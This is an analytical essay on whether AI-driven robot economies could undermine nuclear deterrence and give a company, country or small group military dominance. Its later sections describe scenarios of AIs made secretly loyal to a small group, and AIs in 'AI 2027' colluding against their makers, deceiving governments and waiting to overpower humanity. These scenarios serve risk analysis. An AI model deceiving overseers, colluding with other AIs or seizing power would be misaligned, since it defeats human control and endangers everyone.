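Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, and in *AI 2027* an AI proposes using a few thousand underwater drones to follow enemy submarines. But such drones now have limited range and communications, and the other side could jam them, use decoys or keep its submarines in well-defended waters near home. Tom Stefanick, an analyst cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at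 least 20 years. That period could be much shorter if AI did decades of research in a few years.

Missile trucks may be easier targets because AI is good at searching satellite images. Their owners could respond without advanced AI by hiding the trucks under netting, driving them faster or building dummies.

Blocking launch orders might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most uncertain danger here, but an attacker couldn't test one on the real network without risking discovery and war.

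Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The attacker's main difficulty is that almost everything has to work the first time. The table shows the attacker's odds against a hypothetical rival with 300 nuclear weapons, taking into account every method of stopping those weapons.

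| Chance of stopping each weapon | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

These figures assume that each weapon's chance of getting through is independent of the others. But a decoy that fooled one sensor would probably fool others like it, so many weapons might get through together. An AI could claim 99.99% reliability, but a president would have to decide whether to believe it without a full test.

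Some strategists think an attacker does not need to stop every weapon. In this view, known as damage limitation, losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and being able to reduce the damage makes a country's threats more believable. How much damage a government would accept is a political question. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, even though it alone had nuclear weapons and faced no risk of nuclear retaliation.

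### Whether cheaper weapons would change the balance

The strongest argument that AI could undo nuclear deterrence is about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that second-strike forces have survived because finding and stopping them all would be too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a country can add missiles for much less than its rival must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to reverse this by lowering costs for the country that leads in AI while its rival's costs stay the same.

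In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. If the leader then had four times its rival's output and both spent the same share of it on these weapons, the leader could buy four interceptors for every missile its rival bought. Cheap decoys would reduce that advantage.

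Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve through better thinking alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where production and materials make up 31–51% of spending and the rest goes on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale's forecast does not assume better robots, but a robot economy would make it more plausible.

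A rival could respond by building more missiles, but it would lose that contest if each one cost more than the leader's defence against it. It might then try to slow the leader's AI or negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors. Pimpale doubts the leader would agree to limits that helped only its rival.

### The dangerous interval before the leader has its weapons

Rivals would probably see many of these weapons coming. A country can't fill an ocean with sensors or build a huge missile defence in secret, and Winter-Levy thinks this visible construction would give others time to respond. But if AI software suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence that a country already collected, its rivals might not notice that their submarines or missile trucks had become easier to find.

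*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger by imagining that the United States had built a complete long-range missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could protect its weapons, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, technology advanced slowly enough for both sides to protect their forces, but superintelligence might speed it up so much that countries wouldn't have time to do this.

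Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The United States has attacked Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Attacking a nuclear-armed country that led in AI would be far riskier.

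RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI would bring might increase the pressure on governments to act early, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war when it fears that the American lead will become too large to close. By then, American cyberattacks and the threat of more are slowing China's main AI project by about 25%.

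An industrial leader could become militarily dominant through threats, without fighting a war. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. Other countries might prevent this by threatening war or withholding essential chip-making components unless the leader shared its AI. They would need to act while they were still powerful enough to make the threat believable.

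A government that feared being disarmed by a first strike might also make accidents more likely, by letting junior officers launch nuclear weapons or by deciding to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed when they are more confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A leading country that tracked every enemy submarine to make itself safer could therefore end up in more danger.

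### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a strategic monopoly through superintelligence, others would disable its project before it finished. They could escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Because each government would know this in advance, none would try to gain such a monopoly.

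Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already roughly the situation, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to protect. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long. To keep a dispute from turning into a wider war, they recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage would still slow the project and force its owner to spend heavily on protection. This is a good argument that sabotage would cause delay, but a weaker one that the threat alone would prevent a race.

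Timing and secrecy cause further problems for MAIM. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence explosion could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most forecasts put it at months to years. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that observing a rival's progress is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A government might attack too early because of a false report, or miss the real breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but say it would exist in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

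Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the odds for a case in which the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is

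0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The same figures give a 17% chance that China carries out such attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that deterrence could fail in a very dangerous way.

Sabotage would also be less effective against a robot economy that needed only human-level AI. Its factories, mines and power stations would be spread across a country, and no single step would clearly mark the start of a bid for dominance. To stop it, an attacker would have to bomb much of the country's industry, which would be war rather than sabotage.

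Some RAND researchers prefer to make countries harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous race. They want the United States to protect its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter new weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A follower that could reliably retaliate after being attacked would have less reason to attack the leader, but resilience would not stop the leader's growth.

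### Build times and head starts

Leads in AI are now short. In 2026 a few American firms had the most capable model two months before others. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain begins three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two of their critics put the United States and China only months apart, although they think an intelligence explosion could widen the gap.

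Weapons usually take longer than that. Converting a car plant would take six to ten months, before the new factory had produced much. The missile defence system that Winter-Levy mentions would take 20 years at a steady $175 billion a year. If spending began at that rate and doubled every year along with the economy, the total after t years would be

175 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2 billion dollars

It would reach $3.5 trillion in a little under four years. A system that cost ten times as much would take about seven years. If AI cut the cost of that more expensive system tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, the time would fall back to about four years. These times leave out testing and the slow first years of the build-out, when Binder expects total output to take several years to double.

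A follower two years behind would therefore have a robot economy of its own before the leader finished. It could not match the leader's output, but it could build more submarines, missile trucks and decoys. If output doubled every year, a six-month head start would give the leader only about 40% more output than an otherwise equal follower, much less than Russia's advantage over Ukraine.

A short head start could be enough for military dominance if output doubled every month, because the leader's output would grow 64-fold in six months. It could also be enough if the decisive weapon were software, such as a cyberattack that disabled a rival's communications, because software needs no new factories. The fastest route to dominance would therefore depend more on superintelligence than on robots. If human-level AI ran the robot economy, as Binder assumes, an attempt to disarm a nuclear power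 would probably take years and be visible from the start.

The first country to build superintelligence might not keep its advantage. In a July 2026 paper, RAND argues that a country that didn't reach advanced AI first could later pull ahead if it was better at managing AI's risks and recovering from accidents.

### Telling a temporary edge from dominance

A country could test its tracking system on its own submarines for a year or more, with the crews free to change their routes, use decoys and add new equipment. If the system lost the submarines every time the crews changed tactics, it would provide only a temporary edge. If it kept finding them all, and also worked against allied submarines of different designs, rivals would have good reason to worry. Governments would keep the results secret, but outsiders could watch whether the country kept buying missile submarines. It would be less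 likely to buy them if it expected rivals to be able to track them soon too.

The most useful figure for missile defence would be the cost of stopping one more warhead and dealing with its decoys. The leader's advantage would last only if that cost stayed below the price of the warhead and decoys, even after the rival had redesigned them. Intercepting one old missile would be little evidence that the defence could do this.

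In a conventional war, observers could measure how long each new weapon kept its advantage. In Ukraine, new weapons often lost theirs within months. If the weaker side could still counter new weapons that quickly, the leader would have to keep replacing them to stay ahead. If the leader introduced new weapons faster than its enemy could counter the old ones, its advantage would grow with each new weapon.

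The clearest political sign of military dominance would be a nuclear-armed rival giving way on something it had always treated as vital, such as its territory or the survival of its government. Trade concessions would be much weaker evidence, because countries often make them to richer partners. North Korea has refused to give up its nuclear weapons despite decades of pressure from countries with about 1,000 times its output.

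## Whether the advantage would go to a company, a country or a small group

Turning a robot economy into military power takes advanced AI, a large industrial base and command of both, and no single country or group may have all three. American companies lead in AI, while China has more factories. Within either country, control could pass to a company, a few officials or the AI itself.

### A lead in AI against a larger industrial base

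Suppose a country that leads in AI starts its robot economy L years before a rival with k times as much industry. By the time the rival starts, the leader has multiplied its own industry by 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time. To be level with the rival at that point, it needs a head start of

L = T × log₂ k

One doubling time therefore offsets a rival with twice the industry, and three doubling times offset a rival with eight times as much.

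For the United States and China, the answer depends on what counts as industry. The table uses rough recent figures, and its last column shows how fast output would have to double for a six-month lead to be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues give American AI about that lead in mid-2026 in their scenario.

| What is counted | China's size relative to the US | Head start needed if output doubles every year | Doubling time at which six months is enough |
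|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in manufacturing | 1.6 times | 8 months | 9 months |
| Electricity generation | 2.3 times | 14 months | 5 months |
| Steel production | 12 times | 3 years 7 months | 7 weeks |

Electricity is probably the best measure for the first few years, because its supply would expand slowly. The formula also overstates the leader's advantage at the start, when growth is slow. At the pace in Binder's model, the United States would need almost four and a half years to reach China's present electricity supply. Allied factories and AI that kept finding faster ways to build would both shorten that time.

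A lead in AI is also easier to lose than a lead in manufacturing, because a thief can copy an AI model's files but not a steelworks. When the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether China might steal a leading American company's model, he called it "quite plausible".

### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

On a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows. Such governments could hold down consumption and reinvest more of their output, and they might be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

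Reinvestment could matter more than a head start. On Binder's figures, reinvesting three-quarters of output instead of half would cut the doubling time from 20 months to a little over 13. A country that did so could start two years after an equally industrialised rival and still catch up within four years.

China already invests about 40% of its output, roughly twice the American share. In a Hoover Institution interview, Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, argues that China's manufacturing, electrification and constant building give it a growing edge, while regulation, lawsuits and political deadlock hold Western democracies back. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University points out that many of the inventions behind clean energy came from the United States, yet China now dominates the supply chains. This is a fairly close precedent for one country inventing the AI and another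 building the robots.

However, a high rate of investment doesn't guarantee fast growth. China has spent heavily on flats that nobody lives in, and a government with the power to order factories built might build the wrong factories. Democracies can also build quickly in an emergency. In the Second World War, American tank output grew much faster than Soviet output, although the Soviet Union was then moving its factories away from an invading army. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would remove many of the obstacles that Wang describes.

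Central planning might be less of a handicap than it used to be, because a robot economy would mostly make machines for its own use in its early years, and a planner can calculate how much steel those need. A good objection to planning a consumer economy, raised by a listener to the Davidson and MacAskill episode, is that superintelligence could work out what a chair costs to make but might still need prices to learn how much people want one.

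The United States might make up for a smaller industrial base with a lead in space. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduces a November 2026 discussion in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. They also discuss how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. A launch monopoly could bring early military benefits, but it would not supply the steel and electricity needed for the first few doublings on Earth.

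### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Kokotajlo thinks a single company might be able to outgrow everyone else combined, even without close help from its government. It would first need to reach superintelligence months before its competitors. It could then sell software, drugs, films and advice, and spend the income on raw materials and labour to build its own robots and factories. It would keep its best AI and machines and sell only the second-best. Once its industry was larger than the rest of the world's, it would have little use for money.

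Davidson considers this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". In his note for Forethought, he puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. He generously assumes that the company already has $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by then.

The table shows how long the company would need at slower rates if nobody else's capital grew. The last column is for a more favourable case, in which only a tenth of the world's capital is of much use to a robot economy. That tenth would include machine tools and power stations, for example, but few offices.

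| Doubling time | Time to pass $400 trillion | Time to pass $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 16 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |

Even in the favourable case, the company's capital would have to double about every seven weeks to pass the rest within nine months. Davidson expects it to double yearly soon after AGI, which would be far too slow. He has since become somewhat more confident in the scenario, because a company that had gone through an intelligence explosion would have AI well beyond AGI when it began to build.

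The company would also have to keep its lead in AI. The leading AI companies are now only months apart, so customers could use one company's offer to bargain with another. Davidson suggests that a company could protect its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging its competitors.

Many of those customers would own factories abroad, and foreign governments could tax what those factories made. Specialised suppliers would be in an even better position. Kokotajlo thinks the company could get around ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, by buying it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the company instead. Davidson replies that much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on offline computers, and that its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output. Rebuilding them would take months, and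 the company might not have that much time.

The most serious obstacle for a company is its own government, which would see a private business acquiring enough industry to arm itself. Binder notes that the export controls on Claude Fable 5 came only days after its release. A company might resist through lobbying and the courts, or by making officials depend on its AI, but it would have to do so before it had an army.

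In *AI 2027*, the government and the leading AI company, OpenBrain, share control instead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of five trailing AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. An Oversight Committee of 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials, including the President, then commands the AI. Shared control seems more likely than a company winning alone, because OpenBrain needs the government's protection and the government needs OpenBrain's engineers, though it would still leave very few people in charge.

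### Rulers who no longer need their people

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given people some power over their rulers. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), an interview with Davidson, begins with a similar observation that the Industrial Revolution allowed democracies to dominate because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use the new technology. Binder fears that automation will reverse this. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, he writes, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

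Evidence from real oil states only partly supports this. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates levy no personal income tax and do not let voters choose their governments. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its people heavily. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it with the help of oil money. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers, but they don't always.

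Full automation would make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does, because oil states still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off the Shah's main source of income. His government fell in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral. A ruler whose oil workers and soldiers were obedient robots would have faced neither problem.

People might still live well under such a ruler, but nobody could force the ruler to provide for them. In an interview with Forethought, the economist Sam Hammond discusses the Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. Emirati citizens are well off, but they make up only about a tenth of the population, and their rulers decide what they receive. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.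 If output had grown 100-fold, providing that standard would take little more than a tenth of it.

### Whoever the robots obey

Even dictators depend on officials and officers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow to take power, but commanders would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. According to a Forethought discussion of liberalism and AI, AGI could strengthen autocracy because rulers with loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers would no longer need human supporters.

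Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how this could lead to a coup. Once a country's robot forces are stronger than its human ones, whoever the robots' AI obeys can take power. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. That AI would help build its successors and pass on the same loyalty, until AIs loyal to the group were running the government and the army. A president could also openly claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief. Or a chief executive could use legitimate authority over one AI to order it to make its successor secretly loyal, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think might not be illegal.

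A leader might not need robot soldiers to take control. A president could replace officials with loyal AIs, use superintelligent advice to win elections and deny that advice to opponents. Elections would continue, but the AIs could manipulate public opinion or fake the results.

These dangers depend on how developers train the AI and who can inspect it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training military AI to obey the law and to stay out of constitutional disputes that are truly unclear. Before it was deployed, testers would try to talk it into helping with a coup. Research AIs would refuse to secretly change their successors' goals. In the scenario, every member of the Oversight Committee can read the others' conversations with the AI, so no member can secretly use it to plot.

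Such rules protect the members from one another better than they protect everyone else. If the whole committee agreed to keep power, its shared records would not stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the committee would give up control, perhaps because some members warned Congress, but also that it would keep control indefinitely.

The country most likely to outgrow the rest might be one where a small group has already taken power from the citizens in a coup. Davidson thinks such a group might want world dominance enough to block the trade that spreads technology abroad, and its AIs could enforce the ban throughout the economy.

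### If the AI pursues its own goals

All of these outcomes assume that the AI obeys somebody. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate against their makers. They persuade their governments to replace them with a shared successor, which keeps building factories while politicians appear to govern. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is obedient, but the Chinese one betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. By then China has built a large robot economy but has no control over it.

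A robot economy makes this danger worse because an AI would no longer depend on people. In the race ending, the AI avoids risky moves while people still have nuclear weapons and more physical power, and it attacks only once its robots can replace people. If Lee is right that machines will need people for decades, a hostile AI would have to wait much longer to attack or keep people working for it.

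Being first to build superintelligent AI is worth less if there is a chance that nobody will control it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values its own victory at 100, a rival's victory at 30 and a world run by a hostile AI at 0. The government can build carefully or speed up, and its rival will match whichever pace it chooses.

| | Chance of beating the rival | Chance that the winner's AI obeys | Average value |
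|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pace | 50% | 80% | 52 |
| Faster pace | 80% | 50% | 43 |

Speeding up makes victory much more likely but leaves the government worse off on average. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of an obedient AI stayed above about 60%. A government that considered a rival's victory as bad as a hostile AI would value both at 0, and so would accept more risk. If the chance of an obedient AI were 50%, as in the table, speeding up would leave that government no better or worse off on average.

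Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, concludes instead from the same danger that every month of lead matters for safety. But a developer uses up its lead when it slows down to work on safety. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain loses its lead by stopping to rebuild its AI. It gets ahead again only because the President's deal has left it with five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival.
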